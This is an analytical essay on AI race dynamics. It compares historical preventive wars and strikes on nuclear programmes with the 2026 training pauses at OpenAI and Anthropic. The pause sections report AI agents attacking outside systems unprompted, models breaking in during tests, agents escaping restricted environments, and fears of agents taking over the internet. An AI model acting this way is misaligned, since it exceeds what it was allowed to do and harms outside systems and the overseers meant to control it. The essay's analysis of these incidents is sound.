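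Arbel and Tokson make a strong case that today's lead of six to eight months has some value but isn't decisive. Their case against a similar lead becoming decisive later is weaker. They also think that trying to exploit such a lead with systems nobody can reliably control would be reckless, which is an objection to racing even if the lead did prove decisive.

### How leader and follower can both fear delay

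A leader who fears imitation and a follower who fears being left behind can't both be right about the same year, because on any one measure the gap between them can't narrow and widen at once. They can both be right about different years if the lead shrinks until AI begins to improve itself and grows afterwards. In that case, neither has a reason to wait past that date, which is compatible with Clausewitz's claim that *at most* one side can gain from waiting.

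American and Chinese officials may also be looking at different numbers. An American official who reads that the gap is 3 percent will worry about China catching up, while a Chinese official who sees DeepSeek with 32 points against 58 will worry about being left behind.

Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, argues that American fears about China exceed what the measurements support. People in Washington told her that the United States should get further ahead before slowing down, but none of them could say how far would be enough. Many pointed to Chinese strengths in talent, electricity or data, which she thinks matter little in the short run. Of 100 leading Chinese-born researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States but lacks the advanced chips to use it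 on.

 

Unless a leader says how large a lead would be enough, no measurement can show that it has one. The more specific fear that imitation is closing the gap can be tested. If it is, the lag on private tests should shrink over the next year or two, but it has shown no clear sign of shrinking since 2025. The recent obstacles to distillation provide a second test. If Chinese models now fall further behind, imitation probably accounted for much of their progress, and the leader could protect its position without speeding up its own work. If they keep pace, copying contributed less to their progress than American companies suppose. But chip shortages are also getting worse, so it will be hard to separate their effect from that of the obstacles to distillation.

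The follower's fear would look mistaken if the best models kept improving at about 14 points a year while AI did a growing share of the research, or if followers without access to the leader's models matched the next breakthrough as quickly as the last one. The fear would be supported if the leader's scores started rising faster and the gap in points widened. The follower could look for this only in the models the leader has released, and the leader may be using better ones internally.

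## What states did when they expected a rival to overtake them

In AI, both the leader and the follower can point to some measurement that suggests they are losing ground. Government responses to this belief are easier to study in the history of war, because the record is far longer.

Wars that begin because one side fears an imminent attack are rare. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), Dan Reiter examined 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980 and found only three in which the attacker struck mainly for this reason: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and the Six-Day War of 1967. But Reiter was counting preemptive wars, and a declining state usually fears what its rival could do later.

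In *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, Lindley (2006) examined 79 major wars between 1816 and 1997. He counted a war as preemptive or preventive, without separating the two, if a state content with the existing order attacked one that wanted to change it. By his best estimate, 29 percent qualify, or about 23 wars, with a range of 19 to 33 percent under different coding rules. If Reiter is right, most of these must have been preventive. Lindley also found that the attackers in these wars had less than half the power of the states they attacked, as one would expect if Clausewitz's small state were common. However, he inferred motives from a state's general attitude, so his count can miss wars that ambitious states started because they feared decline.

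Neither count includes the declining states that stayed at peace, so neither shows how much expected decline raises the risk of war. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (Bell and Johnson, 2015) comes closer to measuring this. Leaders act on the power they expect a rival to have, but most data sets record only the power it had at the time. Bell and Johnson built a statistical model to forecast each state's power and used it to estimate the state's chance of winning a future war. They found that when this chance rises for one state, its rival becomes more likely to start a war against it.

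This is the most direct support for the idea that expected decline leads to war. But the forecasts come from a model, and leaders at the time may have expected something else. War between any given pair of states is also so rare that it can remain unlikely even after a large proportional increase in risk. If the annual risk were one in a thousand, doubling it would raise it to only two in a thousand.

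### Attacks on nuclear programmes

A state building its first nuclear weapon gives its rivals a clear date to worry about. Sobek, Foster and Robison compared many countries and found that unfinished weapons programmes make armed conflict more likely, as one would expect if rivals try to settle disputes before the bomb is ready.

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) covers every known case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons. States were more likely to do this if they had fought the target before, if the target was highly autocratic, and if the two states' foreign policy interests diverged. The estimated effect of past violent conflict was 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Fox and colleagues got the same figures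 in 2020 when they reran the analysis with the original data and code, which confirms the calculation but not the judgements about which cases to include.

States considered attacks on nuclear programs much more often than they made them. Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi approved a strike on a Pakistani enrichment plant in the 1980s but called it off at the last minute, according to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. The Soviet Union asked for American help in attacking a South African plant in the 1970s, and the United States did not respond positively. Most of the attacks that did happen came during ongoing wars. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) counts only two peacetime attacks from 1941 to January 2012, both by Israel, on Iraq's Osiraq reactor in 1981 and on a Syrian reactor in 2007.

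What holds governments back is less clear. An earlier version of the statistical study, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009), found that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not deter attacks. Yet Fuhrmann's own case histories include Indian officials who feared condemnation and American officials who thought the consequences of attacking China or North Korea would be too severe. One possible explanation is that Fuhrmann and Kreps also studied when states *consider* attacking. The likely consequences could matter little at that stage and a great deal when a leader has to give the order.

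### Acting on suspicion

In the bargaining model of war, a declining side fights because it foresees its decline. *Known Unknowns* (2014), which Monteiro wrote with Alexandre Debs and summarizes in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, argues that this explanation is rarely complete. Most large, rapid shifts in power come from a decision to arm. If rivals could see that decision perfectly, they would attack any state that made it, so no state would make it and there would be no war. If a state can arm in secret, it may be tempted to try, and its rivals may attack on suspicion alone.

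Debs and Monteiro also conclude that the more effective preventive attacks are, the more likely they are to hit states that aren't arming. As a simplified example, suppose a state loses 2 by attacking but, if its rival is arming, has an even chance of preventing a loss of 10. With no firm evidence either way, attacking is worthwhile if the chance that the rival is arming exceeds 40 percent. If attacks always work, that threshold falls to 20 percent.

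In equilibrium, the suspected state arms just often enough to keep its rival at this threshold. If it armed more often, the rival would always attack, and if it armed less often, the rival would never attack and arming would be safe. So 60 percent of attacks made without evidence hit a state that isn't arming when attacks work half the time, rising to 80 percent when they always work. Debs and Monteiro illustrate their theory with the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003. Inspectors later found no active nuclear weapons programme there.

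### Four decisions

The statistics are of little use for understanding how leaders weigh a particular threat. Four well-documented decisions are more useful for this, but they can't be used to estimate how often decline leads to war, because in each case officials were already discussing an attack.

| Decision | Expected shift | How soon | How certain | Expected cost of acting | Action taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
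| Germany, July 1914 | Russia becomes too strong for Germany's war plan | By 1917 | High: Russia had approved the programme | A European war that the generals hoped to win quickly | Backed Austria-Hungary, then went to war |
| United States, 1945–50 | The Soviet Union gets the bomb, then a large arsenal | Early 1950s | High, but the date was wrong | A world war and probably the loss of western Europe | Rejected preventive war and rearmed |
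| United States, 1963–64 | China gets a few bombs | One or two years | High, with gaps in the intelligence | A war with China | Studied an attack and let the test go ahead |
| Israel and the United States, June 2025 | Iran becomes able to build a bomb | Possibly months | Disputed | Lower than for many years | Bombed the nuclear sites |

### Germany and Russia, 1914

In 1914 Russia adopted a programme to enlarge its peacetime army by about 40 percent by 1917, while French loans were paying for faster railways to its western border. The railways threatened Germany's war plan, which was to defeat France first and relied on Russia taking weeks to mobilize. Germany had already tried to keep up by approving a very large expansion of its own army in 1913.

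In the spring of 1914, the chief of the German general staff, Helmuth von Moltke, urged the foreign minister, Gottlieb von Jagow, to bring about a preventive war, according to Jagow's later account. Moltke reportedly said that Russia would finish arming in two or three years and that Germany could still more or less cope with its enemies. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, later conceded that the First World War had in a certain sense been a preventive war.

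Scholars disagree about how much Germany's fear of being overtaken by Russia explains the outbreak of the First World War. Fritz Fischer, in *Germany's Aims in the First World War* (1961), stresses Germany's ambition to become a world power. In *The Origins of Major War* (2000), Dale Copeland argues that German leaders deliberately brought on a major war because they expected Russia to overtake them. Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) spreads responsibility across several governments and describes German leaders as believing that Russia would probably stay out.

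Other historians think Germany took a calculated risk. Its leaders expected that if Russia stayed out, Austria-Hungary would win a local war and Russia's alliance with France might break. If Russia did fight, they preferred to face it in 1914 rather than in 1917. On this reading, Germany risked a major war because it expected to decline, but it did not set out to start one. This weaker claim seems the safest, because it fits both Moltke's warnings and the chancellor's hope of confining the war to the Balkans. But much of what we know about the chancellor's thinking in July 1914 comes from the diary of his aide Kurt Riezler, and historians have disputed whether Riezler later rewrote those entries.

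The generals also misjudged the drawbacks of moving first. They thought a rapid attack gave them their best chance, but the defence was so strong that the western front barely moved for most of the next four years.

### The United States and the Soviet bomb, 1945–50

For four years after 1945, only the United States had nuclear weapons, and few American officials doubted that the Soviet Union would eventually build them. In mid-1949, American intelligence analysts thought 1953 was the most likely date, but the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

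Some Americans wanted to attack before the Soviet arsenal grew. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly suggested starting a war to compel peace. The government disowned the idea, and President Truman said in a broadcast a week later that the United States did not believe in preventive war.

*Historical Trends on Preemption*, a paper released by the Pentagon, says that preventive war was never seriously considered, and that the most important reason was probably a strong moral aversion to starting wars. Officials did express that aversion, but they also had practical objections. A military committee estimated in May 1949 that the planned atomic attack would destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry without forcing a surrender or stopping the Soviet army from overrunning western Europe. NSC 68, the policy paper that set out American strategy in April 1950, called a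 surprise attack repugnant to many Americans and also expressed doubt that one would work.

Both reasons pointed the same way, so this case can't show which was decisive. It does show that a state can reject preventive war and still move early, because the United States sped up its own programme instead of attacking its rival's. Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb in January 1950. NSC 68 then warned that by 1954 the Soviet Union might have enough bombs for a devastating surprise attack, and it recommended a rapid military build-up.

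### The United States and the Chinese bomb, 1963–64

Moral aversion alone probably did not rule out attacking in 1950, since the next generation of officials studied an attack on China. President Kennedy feared that a nuclear-armed China would behave more aggressively. According to Fuhrmann, the options included using tactical nuclear weapons against Chinese facilities and sending Taiwanese saboteurs to destroy key plants.

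William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson used declassified records to reconstruct the American debate over attacking China's nuclear programme in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000). In July 1963 Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would accept or join action against the programme, but Khrushchev showed no interest. At the State Department, the analyst Robert Johnson argued that a small Chinese arsenal would do little to change the balance of power, because the United States would remain vastly stronger. An attack might also delay the programme by only a few years. In September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb a month later.

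American analysts had expected the first Chinese bomb to use plutonium, but the test showed that it used enriched uranium, which came from a plant they didn't think was ready. Bombing the reactor they were watching might have left the source of the fuel untouched.

### Israel, the United States and Iran, 2025

Before the attacks of June 2025, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. A bomb needs uranium enriched to about 90 percent. Iran denied wanting a bomb, and American intelligence agencies had said in March that they did not believe it was building one. Israel said Iran was secretly preparing to build one.

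Iran had recently become easier to attack, because Israel had badly damaged its air defences in October 2024. *Attacking Iran's Nuclear Program* (Eisenstadt, 2025) reported in March 2025 that many Israelis saw Iran's weakness as a unique opportunity. This gave Israel a second reason to hurry, since Iran could rebuild its defences as well as improve its ability to make a bomb. Israel attacked on 13 June, and American aircraft bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. Israel called its attack preemptive, but by Gray's definitions it was preventive, because the feared weapon did not yet exist.

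In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps judged an attack on Iran's nuclear programme less likely than the press implied, partly because Israel and Iran had never fought each other directly. By 2025 the two countries had done so, exchanging missiles and air strikes twice in 2024. Fuhrmann and Kreps also doubted that an attack would work, because Iran had spread the programme across many sites, might have hidden others, and had the experts to rebuild.

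The bombing of Iran's enrichment plants had mixed results. It destroyed or badly damaged the known plants, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). A leaked American assessment put the delay to the programme at a few months, while American officials later claimed it was about two years. Iran had declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. As of November 2026, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had never visited it and did not know exactly where it was, according to The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026).

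The attack did not settle the matter. In late February 2026, the United States and Israel began a second war against Iran, which President Trump again justified as a way to keep the country from building a nuclear bomb.

### What separates the cases

In all four cases a state expected to decline, but only two ended in an attack. German leaders in 1914 and American leaders in 1950 both feared a large shift in power, and both knew that acting could mean a war between great powers. The German generals thought they could win such a war quickly, whereas American planners doubted that their bombs would win one. In 1964 the expected shift was too small to justify the risk, and in 2025 the attacker's likely losses looked unusually small. These cases fit the bargaining model, in which a shift leads to war only if it is large compared with the losses from fighting. They are weak evidence for the model,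 though, because with so few cases one can nearly always find a difference that fits.

History suggests that a government that fears being overtaken in AI is more likely to spend heavily on its own programme than to attack its rival's. Germany responded to such a fear with heavy spending in 1913, as did the United States in 1950.

In the raids of 1981 and 2007 and the bombing of 2025, nuclear-armed states (Israel is widely believed to be one) attacked states without the bomb to keep them from catching up. This fits Burdette and Demelash's judgement that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. Fuhrmann adds that every attack on the facilities of a state without nuclear weapons had a non-democratic target. There is therefore little precedent for a follower attacking the programme of a leading democracy, though Iraq fired missiles at Israel's main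 nuclear plant during the 1991 Gulf War and missed by a wide margin.

### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

The main statistical study covers only targets without nuclear weapons, which the United States and China already have. States have considered attacking nuclear-armed rivals. The Soviet Union did so during its 1969 border conflict with China, but held back. The record of attacks on weaker states may therefore greatly overstate the danger of an open attack on an American or Chinese AI project. It is less informative about covert sabotage.

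AI progress is also harder to measure than a nuclear programme. Before the bombing, inspectors could put Iran's most highly enriched uranium at 440.9 kilograms, and they knew roughly how much a bomb would need. No comparable quantity shows how close an AI developer is to a decisive system. Satellite images can show a data centre but not what its chips are doing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that two governments could therefore disagree about which is stronger, and warns that both could enter a war expecting to win.

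Software is also harder to destroy than a reactor. Osiraq was a single building that Iraq could not copy, but a developer can keep copies of a trained model in many places, so bombing a data centre removes computing power but not necessarily the model. Even a physical site can be hard to disable for long. In the Second World War, Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on the Norwegian plant that supplied Germany's nuclear programme and set production back by only a few months. AI's closest equivalent to Osiraq is probably the factories in Taiwan that make a large share of the world's advanced chips. Destroying them would hurt nearly every developer, though, and would leave the chips already in use untouched.

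In Debs and Monteiro's theory, these two differences have opposite effects. Because AI work is easy to hide, governments have more reason to act on suspicion. But if attacks seldom succeed, governments need stronger suspicion to justify one. In the example above, an attack that succeeds only a quarter of the time is worth making only if the chance that the rival is arming exceeds 80 percent. A cyberattack with a cost of 0.5 instead of 2 would lower that threshold to 20 percent.

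Iran's experience is also relevant to the proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues that states threaten sabotage to obtain inspections of AI projects. Before the United States and Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, the IAEA inspected Iranian facilities almost daily, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Iran has since kept inspectors out of the bombed sites, and they can no longer verify where its enriched uranium is. Iran accuses the two countries of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for the attacks, and argues that it need not accept full monitoring while under threat. Harvard's Belfer Center had warned that attacks could drive a nuclear programme underground and give outsiders a false sense of security. A threat that hasn't been carried out might still persuade an AI developer to accept inspectors, but only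 if the developer believed that their reports wouldn't help a rival choose its targets.

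## The pauses of 2026 and what explains them

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic several times stopped part of their work, even though each had rivals close behind. Governments that feared being overtaken have usually armed faster. The companies announced no joint pause, and Google kept releasing models, so these were not the general standstills that puzzled Clausewitz. But his argument allows one side to wait if it expects a better moment later. Whether this explains the pauses depends on what the companies stopped, when they stopped it and how much they lost by stopping.

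### What stopped and what continued

In July the signatories of an open letter asked governments to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. They wanted the means to slow down later, not an immediate slowdown.

The question became more urgent that month, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked outside computer systems that nobody had told them to attack, and Anthropic disclosed less severe incidents involving its own models. In August, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that many people had become far more alarmed as details emerged.

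OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 31 August, Anthropic described its own summer pauses in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI paused training again in September and said it restarted on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It announced the restart on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

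On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data.

| Pause | What stopped | What prompted it | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, two weeks, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | The July attack | The release of GPT-6 Astra, from 3 September |
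| Anthropic, several weeks, announced 31 August | Outside cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Break-ins by its models during tests | Model releases, including Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | A research model gained limited internet access | Security tests in which AI agents tried to break out |
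| Anthropic, November to at least January | Pretraining of its next model | No incident, according to Amodei, but a higher standard for security and alignment | Smaller research projects and some releases |

Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models. It did so only after releasing Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Small-scale research and development continued inside the company, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

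Anthropic's staff also kept working. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others. It had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

A company can delay one training run and still move faster than before. On 5 November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported an outside group's finding that Anthropic was developing AI twice as quickly as a year earlier. At that pace, even if Anthropic lost six weeks of a year, it would still make nearly 1.8 times the previous year's progress.

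### What the two companies proposed

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published on 12 September, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and the July attack had shown what a badly aligned group of agents might do. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. He argued that a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers could not have learned much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones available then.

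Amodei said that pacing did not mean halting training. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies, that companies in democracies coordinate their pace with government help, and that governments seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed the same day that the industry needed to pace frontier development, and that Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right.

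The November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. In a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei estimates that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a race. Six weeks is about 12 to 23 percent of the lead he claims over China.

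Amodei also proposes a waiting period before a new model helps to build its successor. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait for any model that advances the frontier, with an exemption for safety and security research. He wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

Such a rule delays research little while a new model is only slightly more useful than the last one, because researchers can keep using the old one. Suppose the new model would make research 20 percent faster. In a 14-day wait, researchers using the old model do what would have taken just under 12 days with the new one, so the company loses a little over two days. In a 90-day wait, it loses 15 days. If the new model would double the speed of research, the company would lose 7 and 45 days. The rule therefore slows research only slightly today, and will slow it substantially only if recursive self-improvement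 gets under way.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied within hours in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, and proof that safeguards are adequate before a developer passes each in a series of capability thresholds. They favour measuring capability with *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI promised to publish its own progress on this measure even though the information is competitively sensitive. If rivals did the same, each would have a better idea of how far ahead or behind it was.

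### Rules that depend on rivals

Both companies' safety rules take competitors into account. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy in which it had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

As one commenter on StanislavKrym's post explains, a company that thinks rapid development has an 80 percent chance of going well in its own hands and 60 percent in a rival's would expect to make matters worse by stopping alone. This is Tan's saviour premium again, and every developer can reason the same way about the others. Pausing only with a lead is better than never pausing, since a company that is well ahead can stop without letting a rival overtake it. But if leading companies are rarely more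 than a few months apart, the condition will rarely be met unless a few months counts as a significant lead.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, allowed it to loosen its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed and announce the adjustment publicly. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* reports that Altman and Brockman now argue for shared standards so that greater caution does not put a company at a disadvantage.

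Anthropic had also called for a slowdown in June. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* describes the call as a pledge the company would never have to keep, because it applied only if every rival slowed too. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't think the call was genuine, and that there was no chance of a slowdown because Musk would never take part.

The national version of the condition depends on the claim that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but objects that Amodei asserts this danger more than he demonstrates it.

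If companies followed these rules literally, they would rarely pause. But both companies paused without waiting for anyone else, so something other than the rules must explain the pauses.

### Near equality and better moments

A balance of forces is the easiest explanation to reject, and Clausewitz also rejected it as an explanation for pauses in war. The leading American companies were about as close to one another in 2025 as in the second half of 2026, and first place changed hands every few weeks throughout. Because the balance was about the same in both years, it can't explain why companies paused in August and September 2026 but not the year before.

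Waiting for a better moment explains the pauses better, but a safer time to train isn't necessarily a better competitive position. OpenAI had good reason to think that training would be safer after it had fixed its security. This doesn't mean it expected to gain on Google or Anthropic in the meantime. A company that stops while its American rivals continue will normally lose ground to them.

Anthropic's position relative to Chinese companies may have been improving. The same commenter on LessWrong suggests that Chinese companies were falling behind because distillation had become harder, and that this made American developers less afraid that they would catch up. Some of the evidence about recent leads fits this explanation, though the trend is too new to be sure of.

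Anthropic could also have had a competitive reason to improve its security before training. Suppose its lead over China was nine months, the middle of Amodei's range, and theft of the new model would erase that lead. With a 20 percent chance of theft, the expected lead is 7.2 months. A six-week delay shortens the lead to about 7.6 months, but if better security cuts the chance of theft to 5 percent, the expected lead is still about 7.2 months. Any greater reduction in risk makes the delay worthwhile on competitive grounds alone. The theft figures are invented, and a thief without enough chips would gain less from the model, but the example shows that a company can care a great deal about winning and still delay.

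This reasoning suits the November delay much better than the earlier pauses, which were mainly about systems getting out, not about thieves getting in.

### How little a pause costs

At the recent pace of about 14 index points a year, a company that made no progress for 11 days would fall behind by 0.4 points, and one that made none for six weeks would fall behind by 1.6. These pauses set companies back by at most that much, since other work continued. Pausing also put little at risk for a company that could expect to lose first place within weeks anyway.

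OpenAI nevertheless says its September pause did hurt its competitive position, and Amodei makes a similar claim about Anthropic's past choices. The most persuasive example is Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model from February to June because, it said, the model was too good at finding software vulnerabilities. Tech Trenches reports that Amodei later wrote that this had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Customers who might have paid for Mythos could not use it, whereas the model Anthropic delayed in November did not exist yet.

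Anthropic's shares rose 5 percent on the day the November delay was announced, according to CNBC figures cited in *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a Bulgarian news report. But some funds had to buy the stock that day because an index provider was adding it to its indexes, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the essay.

A company could pause because it had little to lose by doing so. It had just as little to lose in 2025, so this doesn't explain why the pauses happened in 2026.

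### Knowledge of rivals and of oneself

Clausewitz argues that generals hold back partly because they can't see the enemy and overestimate his strength. If uncertainty about rivals had the same effect on AI developers, they would cite it as a reason to wait. OpenAI instead complains that it often has to make safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards, and it paused in September despite that uncertainty.

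The important uncertainty was about the companies' own systems. During the September pause, OpenAI set agents to attack its defences, and the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them leave their restricted environments and reach the live internet. Each discovery made it more valuable to look further before restarting. This option value of waiting did not depend on any belief about what Google was doing.

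It also explains why the pause was short. OpenAI resumed once it had repaired what it found. Clausewitz's puzzle excludes the time an action itself requires, and repairing unsafe equipment arguably counts as such time, since a factory that shuts down a faulty machine isn't waiting for a better moment to compete with a rival.

### Shared danger or trouble at home

Amodei's September essay is largely about a shared danger. A group of agents that took over much of the internet would harm both Anthropic and OpenAI, no matter which of them built it. Fudenberg and Koh's models show how such a danger can lead two rivals to stop, provided each sees the other slow down and responds.

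There is little sign of that response in 2026. OpenAI's September pause ended too quickly to provoke much of a response. Rivals had longer to respond to Anthropic's delay, which it disclosed to investors in October, but Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, ending with Gemini 4 Neon. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Google's claim that Neon ranked first on an index of coding agents. Google had probably trained these models before it heard of the delay, so their release doesn't prove that it refused to slow down. OpenAI also released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz's *AI #197* described in early December as the latest frontier model.

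A company might still act alone against a shared danger if it thought the danger severe enough. But Amodei said the useful amount of extra time was a year or two, and six weeks is about a ninth of the lower figure. He is probably willing to accept only a short delay alone and wants the law to impose the rest on every company. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) cites critics who think even his legislation would be too weak, including Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI.

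The summer and September pauses are better explained by a simpler cause, the risk to the pausing company itself. Each pause followed an incident involving the company's own models. If the company carried on and the same thing happened again, it could expect embarrassment, angry victims and perhaps lawsuits, even if the incident posed no threat to the rest of the industry. Pausing was also easier because the company stood to lose little by falling behind.

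### Liability, elections and the stock market

The November delay is harder to explain because Amodei says nothing had gone wrong, and because Anthropic had several private reasons to look careful.

Developers faced legal pressure. OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, and plaintiffs were suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX to stop them from developing AI. A record of caution might help a developer in court. But Google faced the same suit and kept releasing frontier models, so legal pressure alone evidently doesn't force a company to slow down.

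New laws were also more likely. Democrats were due to take control of Congress in January, when Anthropic planned to start training, and *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) noted growing calls for restrictions. But Anthropic had disclosed the delay in its share prospectus on 26 October, before the November elections, so the election results can't have caused the decision. They may well have influenced when Amodei wrote an essay about it.

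Anthropic's stock market listing gave it reasons both to delay training and to press ahead. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company began trading on 19 November after raising $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record. A serious accident just before the sale would have been ruinous, so Anthropic had reason to take extra care until the shares were sold. But investors like growth, and the prospectus had to warn them that safety measures could slow the company relative to its competitors. If the listing had been the main reason for the delay, Anthropic could have started training on 20 November, but by its own account it was still waiting ten days later.

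A shortage of money also looks unlikely after such a sale. *We Should Slow Down* (2026), an essay supporting the July letter, argues that debts and high valuations push the two leading companies to hurry. A simpler explanation is that Anthropic lost almost nothing by pausing. Another commenter on LessWrong wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the next weeks on the later stages of their training anyway.

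Outsiders can't rule this out. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training begins. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so the company probably did move something. Outside evaluators might confirm the dates, but Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised.

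### The charge of regulatory capture

Some critics think the delay is a way to promote laws that would protect Anthropic from competition. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, argues that the outside auditors would come from a network of organizations with financial and personal ties to the company. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video start-up Argil, adds that when rules are designed for companies with large legal teams, incumbents get to write them and keep new competitors out. He also complains that Amodei has no plan for controlling the officials who would control AI.

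The reply is that much of Amodei's proposal would hurt Anthropic. It would exempt most start-ups because it would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, as Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains. States could pass stricter laws. Companies would remain liable for harm caused by carelessness even if they followed every rule, and a company seeking protection would normally ask for the opposite.

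The rules could favour the leader or its rivals, depending on how they were drafted. A waiting period only for models that advance the frontier would hold back the leader and leave followers free to catch up. A capability threshold could favour the leader, which might already have paid for the required safeguards by the time a smaller rival reached the threshold. The critics are right to ask who would choose and pay the evaluators. But a company can profit from a good rule, so its motives don't settle whether Congress should pass the law.

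### What would tell the explanations apart

If rivals regularly speed up when one company pauses, the pausing company is giving up a competitive advantage, and a strategy of waiting for shared restraint is failing. If rivals slow down too, shared danger becomes a much better explanation for the pauses. The dates of new training runs would be better evidence than release dates, which reflect decisions made months earlier.

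It would also help to know whether larger leads bring longer pauses. Anthropic's policy and the model of Armstrong and colleagues both imply that they should, while Fudenberg and Koh's example suggests the opposite. If a pause is for a repair, its length should depend on the repair and not on who is ahead. The 2026 record slightly supports the policy's implication. Anthropic held Mythos back for four months when it had a lead of several months, and delayed pretraining by six weeks when the companies were closer. But one decision concerned a release and the other a training run, and two cases are too few to establish a pattern.

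The hardest test of why a company paused is what it does when a rival overtakes it. It should resume at once if it paused because it was far enough ahead to do so, but finish the safety work first if it paused because its own systems were unsafe. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* reports that Anthropic has said it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. If Google or OpenAI is clearly ahead by then and Anthropic still waits, private advantage will be a poor explanation. If Anthropic starts on time, outsiders will need to know what standard it set itself in November and whether it met or changed that standard.
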